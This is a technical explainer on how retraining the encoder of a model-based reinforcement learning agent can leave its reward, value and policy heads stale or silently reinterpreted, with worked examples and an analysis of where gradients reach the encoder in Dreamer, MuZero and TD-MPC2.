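# Value, reward and policy heads on a retrained latent space in model-based reinforcement learning

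## The parts of the agent and how its heads depend on the encoder

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to predict the results of an action before taking it.

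Three well-known agents of this kind share a design. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which learned those games without access to their rules. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built an agent for continuous control and tested it on 104 tasks, many with simulated robots. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, presented the third generation of Dreamer, which collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. In all three, a neural network called the encoder turns observations into a vector of learned features, the latent state, and small networks called heads compute reward, value and action choices from that vector. Training keeps changing the encoder, so a head can become inaccurate even if neither the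 head nor the world has changed, because the features it receives now represent something different.

### Reward, return, policy and value

An office delivery robot, a stock example in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Prototypical Applications*, is enough to fix the vocabulary. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 when it puts a parcel on the right desk and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

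Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less later rewards count. Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that at γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. Dreamer uses 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over the available actions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the standard definition of a state's value as the expected return from that state for an agent that follows a given policy. With γ = 0.9, suppose the robot is at a fork between two corridors. The short corridor brings the reward on the third step, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 at the fork, and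 the long one brings it on the fifth, which is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. The fork has a value of about 7.3 if the policy picks a corridor by coin toss, and 8.1 if it always takes the short one. Value depends on both the state and the policy, so the correct value estimate changes whenever the policy improves. Some agents instead estimate an action value, written Q, which is the expected return after a particular action. At the fork, Q is 8.1 for turning into the short corridor and about 6.6 for turning into the long one.

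### From observation to latent state to head

The robot has no direct access to facts such as "at the fork, carrying a parcel for desk 12", so the encoder has to condense its camera images into a more useful latent state. Botteghi, Poel and Brune (2022), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this state in general as a function of every observation so far, zₜ = φ(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …, o₀). They add that recent observations usually suffice, or even a single one if it identifies the situation. The delivery robot needs some history, because a picture of the corridor does not show an instruction from a minute ago.

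A world model predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and an action. Because it works on latent states, it doesn't have to predict every pixel. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that a model that had to replicate the full environment would often be intractable. Repeatedly feeding the model's predictions back into it produces an imagined rollout, which is a sequence of latent states that the agent never visited. Dreamer trains its value and policy heads on 16-step imagined rollouts. TD-MPC2 uses imagined rollouts to compare candidate action sequences before executing one.

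A head is a small network that computes one quantity from the latent state. In Dreamer, whose default model has 200 million parameters, the reward head has one layer and the value and policy heads have three each. The planning agent *HaM-World* (2026) uses its reward head to score the imagined steps and its value head to estimate the return after the last one. "Reward head" and "value head" are common terms, but each of the three main agents has its own names for the parts.

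| Agent | Latent state | Reward head | Value head | Policy head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | model state | reward predictor | critic | actor |
| MuZero | hidden state | reward output of the dynamics function | value output of the prediction function | policy output of the prediction function |
| TD-MPC2 | latent representation | reward component | terminal value (Q) | policy prior |

No one assigns meanings to the individual numbers in the latent state. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and exists only to make accurate predictions. If the seventh number rises as the robot nears the desk, it does so only because of the encoder's current parameters. A value head can use that regularity but cannot check whether it still holds. The meaning of a head's output therefore depends on both the encoder and the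 head.

### How the parts learn

A loss measures how far a network's output is from its training target. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower it, and training adjusts the parameters in many small steps that reduce the loss. Because a head computes its output from the encoder's latent state, the gradient of the head's loss passes back through the head into the encoder. A reward error can therefore change both how the encoder turns the robot's camera images into features and how the reward head weighs those features.

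A stop-gradient blocks that path. It passes values forward unchanged, but training treats them as constants, so no gradient flows back through it to the parameters that produced them. With a stop-gradient between the encoder and a head, the head still learns from the latent state, but its loss no longer changes the encoder.

Most of these losses use data from a replay buffer, the store of past experience. For the robot, it would hold camera images, actions and the rewards that followed. TD-MPC2 alternates between updating its networks on samples from the buffer and adding new experience by acting. It can therefore train on the same delivery many times, with many successive versions of the encoder.

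The value head needs one further device. Waiting for the complete return would be slow, and in a task without an end impossible. Bootstrapping replaces the unobserved remainder with another value estimate. The simplest target is

r + γV(next state),

the observed reward plus the discounted value estimate for wherever the agent arrived. One step into the short corridor the true value is 9, so the target for the fork is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is correct. If the value head misjudges the corridor at 4, the target becomes 3.6. Training will then pull the estimate for the fork towards 3.6, and a loss near zero will mean only that the head agrees with its own mistake. Agents commonly compute such targets with a target network, an older or averaged copy of the network, to steady this process.

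### Why the encoder keeps changing

Part of the reason is that when an agent learns while acting, its encoder's training set has no natural point of completion. For example, a robot that has just learned to turn left at a fork starts to visit rooms it has never recorded, and the encoder must find features that tell those rooms apart. Better features lead to a different policy, which brings in different data again.

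The other part is competition among losses. Echchahed and Castro distinguish coupled training, in which policy or value objectives help shape the encoder, from decoupled training, in which they do not. In coupled designs, several losses adjust the same features. The two versions of *FlowMPC* (2026) illustrate the contrast. In the latent version, the consistency, reward, value and action losses jointly shape the representation. In the state-space version, the heads work on an input that none of those losses can alter, so the losses cannot cause drift there.

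A loss aimed at one component can also disturb the others. *VIGOR* (2026), a method for coping with changes in visual appearance, uses a single encoder for its dynamics model, value networks and planner. One of its losses trains the dynamics model to make consistent predictions across altered versions of the same image. According to *VIGOR*, this loss can distort the shared representation, and the distortion then spreads through multi-step imagined rollouts. The method adds a second loss to keep the encodings from shifting.

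Fixing the encoder permanently could make it harder for the agent to learn from new situations. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) tested a milder constraint on an image classifier that learned a series of tasks. They penalized changes to its representation of the first task's images. A stronger penalty reduced these changes and preserved accuracy on the first task, but lowered accuracy on newly introduced tasks. The classifier was not a reinforcement learning agent, and Si and Qin allow that another form of anchoring might do less harm to accuracy on new tasks. But an agent that must keep learning faces a similar choice between a stable representation and better performance in new situations.

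### Drift, stale heads and silent reinterpretation

Representation drift is change over training in the latent state that the encoder assigns to the same observation. If the robot's encoder maps the same photograph of the fork to different vectors in March and April, the representation has drifted. For an encoder with memory, the comparison also requires the same preceding history. Drift is a property of the encoder alone and need not do harm. Si and Qin also trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence while replaying examples of the old ones. The similarity of its internal activity on a fixed set of inputs fell to 0.59 between the most distant checkpoints, but the replay kept accuracy at 0.95 or above in almost every test.

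A head is stale when its outputs have become wrong because it learned from an earlier version of the encoder. Suppose the robot's value head relies on a feature that grows as the desk gets nearer. If an encoder update reverses the sign of that feature, the head will assign its highest values to the far end of the building. Anyone who compares these values with the returns the robot collects will soon notice the error.

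Silent reinterpretation, in which a head comes to track a different feature of the world, is harder to catch because no training label exposes the change. If the robot opened its gripper only above the right desk in every recorded delivery, "the parcel is on the right desk" and "the gripper has just released a parcel" coincide throughout the replay buffer. After an encoder update, the reward head may respond to the parcel's release instead of its position, while its error on the recorded rewards remains zero. It would then output 10 when the planner considers dropping a parcel in the corridor. A robot that still collects rewards would try this, record a 0 and begin to correct the head, but one that has stopped collecting rewards would keep dropping parcels in the corridor.

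Other faults can produce the same symptoms. A poorly trained head was already wrong with the encoder it learned from, and more training on the same latent states may fix it. A change in the task, such as a new rule that parcels go to reception, makes even a matched encoder and head wrong, because the rewards have changed. If the old head still gives correct answers with the old encoder but not with the new one, on the same observations, the encoder update caused the error. For value heads, the policy must also stay fixed in this comparison. An estimate of 7.3 for the fork was right while the robot tossed a coin and is too low once it always takes the short corridor, even if the encoder has not changed.

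The literature uses these terms less consistently. Si and Qin reserve "representational drift" for changes in an internal code that leave behaviour stable, which would exclude every harmful case. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski and colleagues studied representational drift together with "recurrent state staleness", both of which result from acting and training with different versions of the parameters. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) limits "representational drift" to inaccuracy in the memory states that a recurrent network recreates from replay. Results described in these terms can be relevant to stale heads, but they do not all measure the same thing.

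### What ties each head to the world

After an encoder update, a head that keeps training recovers only to the extent that its targets correct it. The reward head has the most stable targets, because the agent stores the rewards it receives from the environment, and these stay the same when the encoder changes. MuZero uses these observed rewards directly as targets. However, a stored reward corrects the head only for situations that occurred, while planning also uses the head to predict rewards in imagined ones. *HaM-World* therefore trains its reward head on predicted latent states, the kind of input the head receives during planning, though this does not increase the number of recorded rewards.

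The value head learns from rewards and its own predictions. How much it relies on those predictions depends on the design. In MuZero's Atari training, the target adds the rewards from several real steps to a value from the agent's search, so any error in that value enters the target. For board games, MuZero uses the final result of the game as the target, without bootstrapping. When an agent learns values from imagined rollouts, as Dreamer mainly does, the rewards in the target are also predicted, so errors in the reward head carry over into the value head.

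The policy head has no record of the right action to learn from. TD-MPC2 trains its policy head to raise the output of the value head, and Dreamer trains its policy head using estimated returns. MuZero trains the policy head to match the result of a search, but the search relies on the current reward, value and policy outputs. The behaviour-cloning head in *FlowMPC* is a partial exception because it learns to imitate given actions, though the policy that produced those actions may not have chosen well.

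This ordering describes where each head's corrections come from, not which head an encoder update will damage most. It suggests where damage can persist, because a policy head can fit a faulty value head very well, and its loss will then not reveal the fault. The policy head receives a better target only after the robot acts badly, the low rewards enter the replay buffer, and the value estimates fall.

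## Working out what an encoder update does to a head

A linear head, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the latent state by a weight and adds up the results. If z is the latent state and w the list of weights, the output is w·z. Suppose that an update to the encoder turns the latent state z of every observation into Mz, where M is a matrix that mixes the old features into new ones. A head that keeps its old weights then changes its output by

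w·(Mz − z).

The bracket is the displacement of the latent state. Multiplying it by w keeps only the part of the displacement that lies along w.

### Harmless drift and reversible drift

A displacement at right angles to w leaves the output unchanged, however large it is. If a reward head has a weight of zero on battery charge, the encoder can double or erase that feature without affecting the predicted reward. The same change would still harm a value head that uses battery charge. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) derives a similar condition for linear readouts of neural activity, but the output stays constant only to first order, that is, for small changes. Larger changes pass through nonlinear responses that mix the harmless directions with the others. This limit applies to artificial networks too.

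Other drift changes the head's output but is reversible. If M is invertible, z can be recovered from Mz. The weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw then satisfy w′·Mz = w·z for every z, so refitting the head restores its old outputs exactly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this freedom in networks with one linear layer as encoder and another as head. Multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the head by its inverse changes the representation but not the outputs. When they moved a network at random among such equivalent versions, a linear decoder fitted to the starting representation quickly lost accuracy, although the network still computed the same function. Because they made these changes themselves, the result shows how far a representation can move without affecting the loss, not how far ordinary training would move it.

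Keeping the weights small narrows this freedom but does not remove it. Braun and colleagues find that the optimal linear networks with the smallest weights share one representation up to rotations and reflections. A loss that only compares latent states with each other also stays the same when they are all rotated together. The stabilizing loss in *VIGOR*, for instance, takes the encodings of a mildly altered and a strongly altered version of the same frame, scales them to length one, and penalizes the distance between them. Rotating both encodings together does not change that distance, so the loss can keep them close to each other without keeping them where they were when an old head was trained.

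### A reward head that ends up reading battery charge

A rotation is enough to make a head track the wrong thing. For this example, let the delivery robot's reward equal its nearness to the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The latent state consists of nearness to the goal, g, and battery charge, b. The reward head has weights w = (1, 0), so it outputs g. In state A, (0.9, 0.2), the robot is near the goal with a low battery, and in state B, (0.1, 0.8), it is far away with a well-charged one. Further training now rotates the latent state by an angle θ, so that it becomes

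(g cos θ + b sin θ, b cos θ − g sin θ).

The unchanged head still outputs the first coordinate.

| Rotation | Old head, state A | Old head, state B | Weights that restore 0.90 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.49 | (0.87, −0.50) |
| 60° | 0.62 | 0.74 | (0.50, −0.87) |
| 90° | 0.20 | 0.80 | (0, −1) |

The two outputs are equal, at 0.70, when tan θ = 4/3, which is an angle of about 53 degrees. Beyond that angle, a planner that relies on the head would rank B above A. At 90 degrees the head's output depends only on battery charge. The outputs are still plausible numbers between 0 and 1, so checking their range or spread would not reveal the fault.

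At 30 degrees, the head's output near the goal drops from 0.90 to 0.88, while its output for B rises almost fivefold. Someone who tested the head only near the goal might conclude that it still worked. Because a rotation is invertible, refitting the weights to (cos θ, −sin θ) restores both outputs at every angle.

### Information that no head can recover

Refitting fails if the encoder no longer distinguishes states that earn different rewards. Suppose it keeps only the sum g + b. State A then produces 1.1, and so does a state C of (0.2, 0.9), in which the robot is far from the goal. Any head, linear or not, must give both states the same output, although their rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. If the two states are equally common, the output that minimizes squared error is 0.55, which is wrong by 0.35 each time. An encoder that shrinks nearness by a factor of 100 is a borderline case. It is mathematically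 invertible, but the refitted head needs a weight of 100 on that feature and will magnify any noise in it a hundredfold.

Such losses are a realistic worry because training on reward or value preserves only the information the target requires. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a Dreamer-style model on images that contained four task variables and a conspicuous distractor. A linear readout could recover the four variables from the images with an R² of about 0.85, where R² is the share of variation that the readout explains. When the readout used the latent state of a model trained with a single value target, R² was only 0.10. A target that covered all four variables raised this to 0.765. In further runs with one to four independent targets, the number of directions brought into the latent state exactly matched the number of targets.

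The experiment examined what enters a representation during training. A natural inference is that the same directions are the first to be lost when an encoder trains further, but the experiment did not test this. A single reward was sufficient where image reconstruction already captured the variables, so an agent that reconstructs its observations should be less likely to lose these variables than one that keeps only what its heads use.

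A linear readout can fail without the information being lost, and Vakalis distinguishes the two. In *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features* (2023), for example, drift made neural responses to neighbouring moments of a scene overlap. Even a retrained linear decoder could not separate their fast-changing motion features, though a nonlinear decoder might have done better.

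Refitting a head can work very well when the latent states contain the information it needs. *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (2026) describes a world model whose latent states differ from those of its DreamerV2 baseline, so eight reward classifiers had to be retrained. After retraining, all eight had a precision of at least 0.97, meaning at least 97% of their positive predictions were correct, and a recall of 1.00, meaning they missed no positive cases.

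### A bound for nonlinear heads

Most heads have several layers, and no single vector w describes how they respond. A cruder limit still holds. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs for two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. If an update moves an observation's latent state from z to z′, an unchanged head h therefore satisfies

|h(z′) − h(z)| ≤ L · ‖z′ − z‖.

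For a linear head, L is the length of w. For a deeper head, the product of its layers' largest stretch factors is a safe value for L, provided the activation functions between the layers do not amplify differences. Three layers that each stretch a vector by at most 2 give L = 8, so a displacement of 0.05 can change the output by no more than 0.4.

The rotation example shows how loose the bound can be. At 30 degrees, with L equal to 1, state B moves by 0.42 and its output changes by 0.39, close to the limit. State A moves further, by 0.48, but its output changes by only 0.02. Applied to each state separately, the bound guarantees the correct ranking of A and B only up to about 27 degrees, half the angle at which the ranking flips. A small product of displacement and a known L is good evidence that a head still works, but a large displacement doesn't show whether it does, so the practical response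 is to run the head and check its outputs.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states the same bound for a small network that adds a bonus to a language model's reward. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the network's output was 0.002 with a frozen encoder and 0.087 with the evolving language model as encoder. The increase is consistent with the bound, but the comparison is rough. A frozen encoder and a frozen head give the same output for the same input, so the remaining 0.002 must have another source, such as changing inputs, which may also have contributed to the larger figure. Variance also doesn't show whether the bonuses became less accurate. The trained model's win rate on a standard benchmark fell from 90.8% to 87.1%, which suggests that they did, though this is one author's result on a system quite unlike a world-model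 agent.

### Heads that train along, trail behind or stay frozen

How long an error lasts depends on what happens to the head while the encoder changes. A jointly trained head updates its weights in the same steps as the encoder. If a step changes the latent state by Δz and the weights by Δw, the output changes by

w·Δz + Δw·z + Δw·Δz.

The term w·Δz is the change in the head's output that drift causes under the old weights. The head's loss pushes the whole sum towards the recorded reward by changing Δw and, if there is no stop-gradient, Δz. Errors from drift should therefore be small and brief on states that the training data cover.

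In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) observed this in a Dreamer agent that learned four small gridworld tasks in sequence and kept all its past experience in the replay buffer. Nijjer measured the difference between the reward head's average output at successful steps and at steps without reward. For the task at which the agent's behaviour deteriorated most, the difference at the end of training was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its original size in three runs, even though the latent states had drifted. The difference was 0.87 on episodes produced by the deteriorated policy, compared with 0.90 on older episodes.

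A head trails when it keeps training but adapts too slowly, perhaps because it has a low learning rate or receives few updates. Its best weights are then a moving target. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, give a limit, up to a constant factor, on the expected squared distance between the current weights and the best ones after t updates:

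(1 − μη)ᵗ · (initial distance)² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)².

Here η is the learning rate, μ a measure of how steeply the loss rises away from the best weights, σ² the noise in the gradients and Δ the distance the best weights move per update. The initial error fades, but the other terms leave some error for as long as the best weights keep moving. Raising the learning rate reduces the error from lagging behind the best weights but increases the error from gradient noise.

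Momentum, which is commonly used and adds part of the previous step to the current one, can make the lag worse. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) prove in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* that, under drift, momentum carries a penalty that grows without limit as the share carried over approaches 1. Both analyses assume a loss with a single, well-defined minimum. A linear head trained with squared error meets that condition if its data vary in every direction, but a deep head generally does not.

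If the encoder in the rotation example turns by 0.1 degrees per update and the head closes 1% of the distance to its best weights each time, the head settles about 10 degrees behind and outputs roughly 0.91 for A and 0.23 for B. Once the encoder stops turning, the remaining error halves about every 69 updates. If the encoder instead turns by more than about 0.75 degrees per update, the lag exceeds 53 degrees and the head keeps ranking B above A, even though it trains at every step.

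A frozen head cannot recover this way. If the encoder rotates by 90 degrees and stays there, the head reads battery charge from then on. Comparing its outputs with logged rewards can reveal the error, but logging more rewards will not correct it. Nijjer froze an actor that had mastered one task, then kept training the world model on another. The actor's average return on the old task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 in three runs. Those runs appear not to have replayed the old task, so the world model may have lost information as well as rearranged it.

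A separate probe in the runs with replay gives more direct evidence of drift. It measured the margin by which old action preferences survived after the current encoder re-encoded the old observations. This margin was −0.25 for the task the agent forgot, and +4.5 and +2.7 for two tasks it retained better.

If the encoder and the heads are both frozen, the heads can't be made stale by an encoder update. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses features from a frozen world model to train heads that predict reward and the end of a game, then freezes those heads before training a policy. The heads can still err on imagined latent states unlike the ones they were trained on.

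### States that the logged rewards do not cover

As in the gripper example, a head that keeps training can still read the wrong feature if two features match throughout the replay buffer. Suppose the robot's charger is beside the goal, and battery charge equals nearness to the goal in every logged state. After an encoder update rotates the latent space by 90 degrees, the old head reads battery charge instead of nearness. Its outputs still match every recorded reward, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't correct the head.

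After a rotation of 60 degrees, the old head outputs 0.50g + 0.87b, which is 37% too high on the logged states. Gradient descent on the reward loss adjusts the head's weights until the output is about 0.32g + 0.68b. Training stops there because this output is correct wherever g and b are equal, as they are on the logged states. For A and B, where g and b differ, the head outputs 0.42 and 0.58, so it ranks them in the wrong order even though the training loss is zero. In the tracking bound, μ is zero in the direction that would separate the two features, so training never corrects the head's error in that direction.

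Lasting reinterpretation can therefore affect a head in any of the three training arrangements if the states involved stay outside the data.

### The objection that joint training solves the problem

When the encoder and its heads always train together, the reward head largely stays matched to the current encoder on well-covered states, and Nijjer's reward measurements support this. The head's recorded targets stay fixed, and both the encoder and the head can adjust to fit them. Drift in such an agent is therefore not enough to show that its reward head is wrong.

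Each update, however, checks only the observations in its batch. Take a linear encoder and an update driven by a value error e on an observation x. The resulting change in the encoder alters the reward output for another observation x′ by

−η · e · (w_reward · w_value) · (x · x′).

The side effect is large if the two heads rely on the same features and the two observations are similar, and the reward loss does not correct it until x′ or a similar observation appears in a later batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the general form for deep networks and call such changes churn. They cite a 2022 finding that a single update of DoubleDQN, an agent without a world model, changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in its replay buffer. This figure shows that joint training leaves many brief errors between corrections,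 but it does not measure encoder drift, because churn comes from the head's layers as well as the encoder's.

Training a head and its encoder together can make the head less accurate on inputs unlike the training data than training the head alone. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves for linear networks that joint training changes the features only along directions that the training inputs span. The head adapts to the changed features and then makes errors on the unchanged ones. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, joint training averaged 85.1% accuracy on data like the training data, against 82.9% for training the head alone. On data from a different source, joint training averaged 59.3%, against 66.2%.

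Starting with a random head caused much of that damage. Fitting the head first and then training both parts raised the second figure to 68.9%, because the encoder changes less when the head already fits well. This supports the objection, since the heads of a running agent are usually well fitted before the next update. But the argument covers only changes caused by the head's own loss, and in an agent with several losses, the others can rotate the encoder's output however well the reward head fits.

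The objection is weakest for heads without recorded targets. In Nijjer's four-task runs, the actor trained throughout, yet its return on one task ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs. Drift cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts still failed to restore the skill in all three runs when the world model was frozen. Imitating the best-scoring imagined rollouts restored it in all three. If an actor's training signal cannot restore a skill while the encoder is fixed, it is unlikely to keep the actor matched to an encoder that is changing.

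The value head may not have survived. Nijjer concludes that it did, because its average output on old-task states rose from 0.84 to 0.91. But value depends on the policy, so an accurate value head should have lowered its estimates on a task that the actor can no longer do.

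## Tracing which losses shape the encoder in Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2

A head that trains jointly with the encoder helps shape the features it reads, while a head behind a stop-gradient must fit the features that the other losses produce. Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2 place their stop-gradients differently. For example, the policy head shapes the encoder in MuZero but not in TD-MPC2.

In plain gradient descent, one update changes the encoder's parameters φ by

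Δφ = −η · Σᵢ βᵢ · (∂z/∂φ)ᵀ (∂Lᵢ/∂z),

where η is the learning rate, z the latent state, Lᵢ the individual losses and βᵢ their weights. The factor ∂Lᵢ/∂z describes how a loss would respond to a small change in the latent state. A stop-gradient between the latent state and a head sets this factor to zero, so the head's loss drops out of the sum. Tracing a loss means following its computation backwards until it reaches either the encoder or a stop-gradient.

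The policy head can influence the encoder even when a stop-gradient keeps the policy loss from training it. The policy helps determine which experience enters the replay buffer, and the value head's targets often depend on the actions the policy prefers. A change in the policy can therefore change how the value loss trains the encoder.

### Dreamer's world-model update

A Dreamer update starts with a batch of recorded sequences, for example 16 sequences of 64 steps. At each step t, a recurrent network computes a memory vector hₜ from the previous latent state and action. The encoder takes hₜ and the current image xₜ and outputs a probability distribution, from which the agent samples a vector zₜ. The model state, which all the heads take as input, consists of hₜ and zₜ. In the delivery robot, hₜ might carry the instruction to go to desk 12, and zₜ what the camera currently shows. Another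 network, the dynamics predictor, estimates zₜ from hₜ alone, and its estimate replaces the encoder's output during imagined rollouts.

In the 2025 version of the agent, Hafner and colleagues train all these parts on the loss

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep.

The prediction loss L_pred sums the errors in the reconstructed image, the predicted reward and the predicted continuation flag, which indicates whether the episode continues. No stop-gradient separates these predictions from the model state, so the reward loss updates both the reward head and the encoder in the same step.

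The other two terms compare the encoder's distribution q with the dynamics predictor's distribution p. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and they differ in the position of the stop-gradient, written sg:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_dyn moves the prediction towards the encoding, while L_rep, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoding towards the prediction and so makes the latent states somewhat easier to predict. When the divergence is below 1, both terms are constant and have no gradient, so only the prediction errors and any other loss attached to the encoder change it.

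The stop-gradient in L_dyn blocks only the gradient through the encoder's output at step t. L_dyn also contains p, which depends on hₜ and therefore on zₜ₋₁, the vector the encoder produced one step earlier. Dreamer passes gradients through the sampling of z, so the formula allows L_dyn to change the encoder through earlier steps in the sequence.

The weight of 1 on L_pred is also a poor guide to how strongly each of its parts affects the encoder. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, which documents a reimplementation of the agent, notes that the image loss by default sums the errors over all pixels before averaging over the batch. A 64 by 64 colour image therefore contributes 12,288 errors per step, while the reward contributes one. Larger rewards would not correct this imbalance, because the reward head outputs probabilities over a fixed set of values, and its gradient depends on those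 probabilities, not on the size of the reward.

Hafner and colleagues give a typical Atari schedule of one update per 128 environment steps. Over a run of 200 million steps, the encoder changes about 1.5 million times.

### Whether Dreamer's critic moves the encoder

The actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts that start at the model states of the replayed batch. In the update cycle PyTorch describes, a stop-gradient first detaches these states, so the losses on the rollouts change only the actor and critic.

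In the first version of the agent, this was the critic's only training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) state in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that the world model, critic and actor train "without sharing gradients". In that design, errors in reward prediction could change the encoder, but errors in value prediction could not.

In the 2025 version, Hafner and colleagues add a second critic loss, computed on replayed sequences with a weight of 0.3, to improve value estimates where rewards are hard to predict. Its targets combine the recorded rewards with returns from the imagined rollouts that start at the same states. Suppose the robot is one step away from a delivery that ends the episode with a reward of 10, but the reward head currently predicts only 2. The critic's target is then 2 from the imagined rollout and 10 from the replayed sequence. If the two losses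 apply to this state with weights of 1 and 0.3, the critic settles at (2 + 0.3 × 10)/1.3, or about 3.8, so the recorded reward only partly offsets the reward head's error.

The 2025 paper leaves some doubt about whether gradients from the new loss also reach the encoder. Its formula for the critic loss lists only the critic's own parameters as trainable, which suggests that they do not. But Hafner and colleagues also describe an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a system to see what that part contributes, in which they stopped the "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the representations. This suggests that value gradients normally do reach the encoder, since otherwise there would have been none to stop.

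PyTorch's documentation is more explicit. It states that the replay loss, which follows the official Dreamer code, also trains the latent representation because the critic's input features stay attached to it. This holds if the world-model loss passes those features on with their gradients. The value head has therefore probably helped shape the encoder by default since the revision. However, the documentation also warns that the official code keeps changing and that PyTorch's presets can differ from the published settings, so whether the value head shapes the encoder may depend on the version of the code.

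One can check this in a Dreamer agent by backpropagating the replay loss alone and inspecting the gradients of the encoder's parameters. If they are all zero, the loss does not move the encoder. The check gives a false result on a newly initialized agent, because Dreamer initializes the output weights of the reward head and critic to zero, and no gradient passes back through a layer of zeros. A few ordinary updates fix this.

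In the 2023 design, a value error could not cause churn in the reward head's output. With the replay loss attached, this effect is present at 0.3 times its full size, because a bootstrapped value estimate can disturb the features the reward prediction depends on.

### Blocking Dreamer's gradients

Hafner and colleagues ran the ablation on 14 varied tasks. One variant stopped the reward and value gradients, so both heads still learned from the model state but no longer shaped it. The other stopped the image reconstruction gradients. They conclude that Dreamer's performance depends mostly on reconstruction, whereas many earlier agents relied on reward and value gradients alone.

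This is encouraging for someone who wants to keep the heads' errors out of the encoder, because the heads can apparently make most of their predictions well enough from features trained without their gradients. But the experiment blocked the reward and value gradients together, so it does not show what the replay critic loss contributes. It also measured the agents' scores, and an agent can score well even if its reward head is wrong about situations the agent rarely visits.

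The result does not mean a Dreamer-style agent has to reconstruct images. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) placed a stop-gradient before the image decoder and shaped the encoder by predicting rewards, continuation flags, values and the actions the agent had taken.

One value network is part of the world model, learns from recorded rewards and shapes the encoder. A separate value network, the critic, learns from imagined rollouts and guides the actor.

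On 20 simulated control tasks with image input, MuDreamer's mean score was 784.7, against 739.6 for the 2023 version of Dreamer. The mean fell to 628.8 when the added value prediction was removed, to 648.0 when the added action prediction was removed, and to 505.4 when both were. The variant without either prediction still had the reward and continuation losses, so those two were a weak substitute for reconstruction.

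Burchi and Timofte also had to prevent collapse, in which the encoder produces nearly the same features for every image. They used batch normalization, which rescales features using their statistics across a batch. Without it, the spread of the encoded features shrank to zero on some tasks, and the mean score fell to 689.5. Refitting a head could not recover the information lost in such a case. The weights of the KL terms also affected the mean score, which was only 601.1 with the 2023 Dreamer's weights.

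The choice of losses also affects which features the latent state keeps. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with unrelated driving videos, their reimplementation of Dreamer averaged 83.6, little better than random actions at 47.9, while MuDreamer averaged 517.0. Dreamer's reconstructions showed the background in detail but lost the robot's body. MuDreamer's decoder, which could not influence the encoder, recovered the body in front of a blurred or plain background. When most of the image is irrelevant, training the encoder through reconstruction can thus make the latent state lose features that the heads need. Each task had three runs, so small differences between the scores are weak evidence, but the gap on the video backgrounds is too large to dismiss.

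### MuZero

MuZero has no decoder, and all three of its heads shape the encoder. An update starts at one point in a recorded game. The encoder turns the observations up to that point into a hidden state, and the dynamics function advances this state five steps using the actions the agent took. The encoder does not process the observations from those later steps, which affect the update only through the recorded rewards, values and search results.

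Schrittwieser and colleagues add up the errors over the steps k, from 0 to K = 5:

l(θ) = Σₖ [lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(yₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

Here rₖ, vₖ and pₖ are the predicted reward, value and action probabilities. Their respective targets are uₖ, yₖ and πₖ, where uₖ is the observed reward and πₖ contains the action probabilities from the search. The search produces πₖ when the agent plays, and a variant called MuZero Reanalyze runs the search again later to update it.

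The gradient of every loss term flows back through the steps before it. If the robot's reward head mispredicts a delivery five steps ahead, the gradient from that error passes through five applications of the dynamics function and then into the encoder. The encoder's single output therefore has to support predictions at every step.

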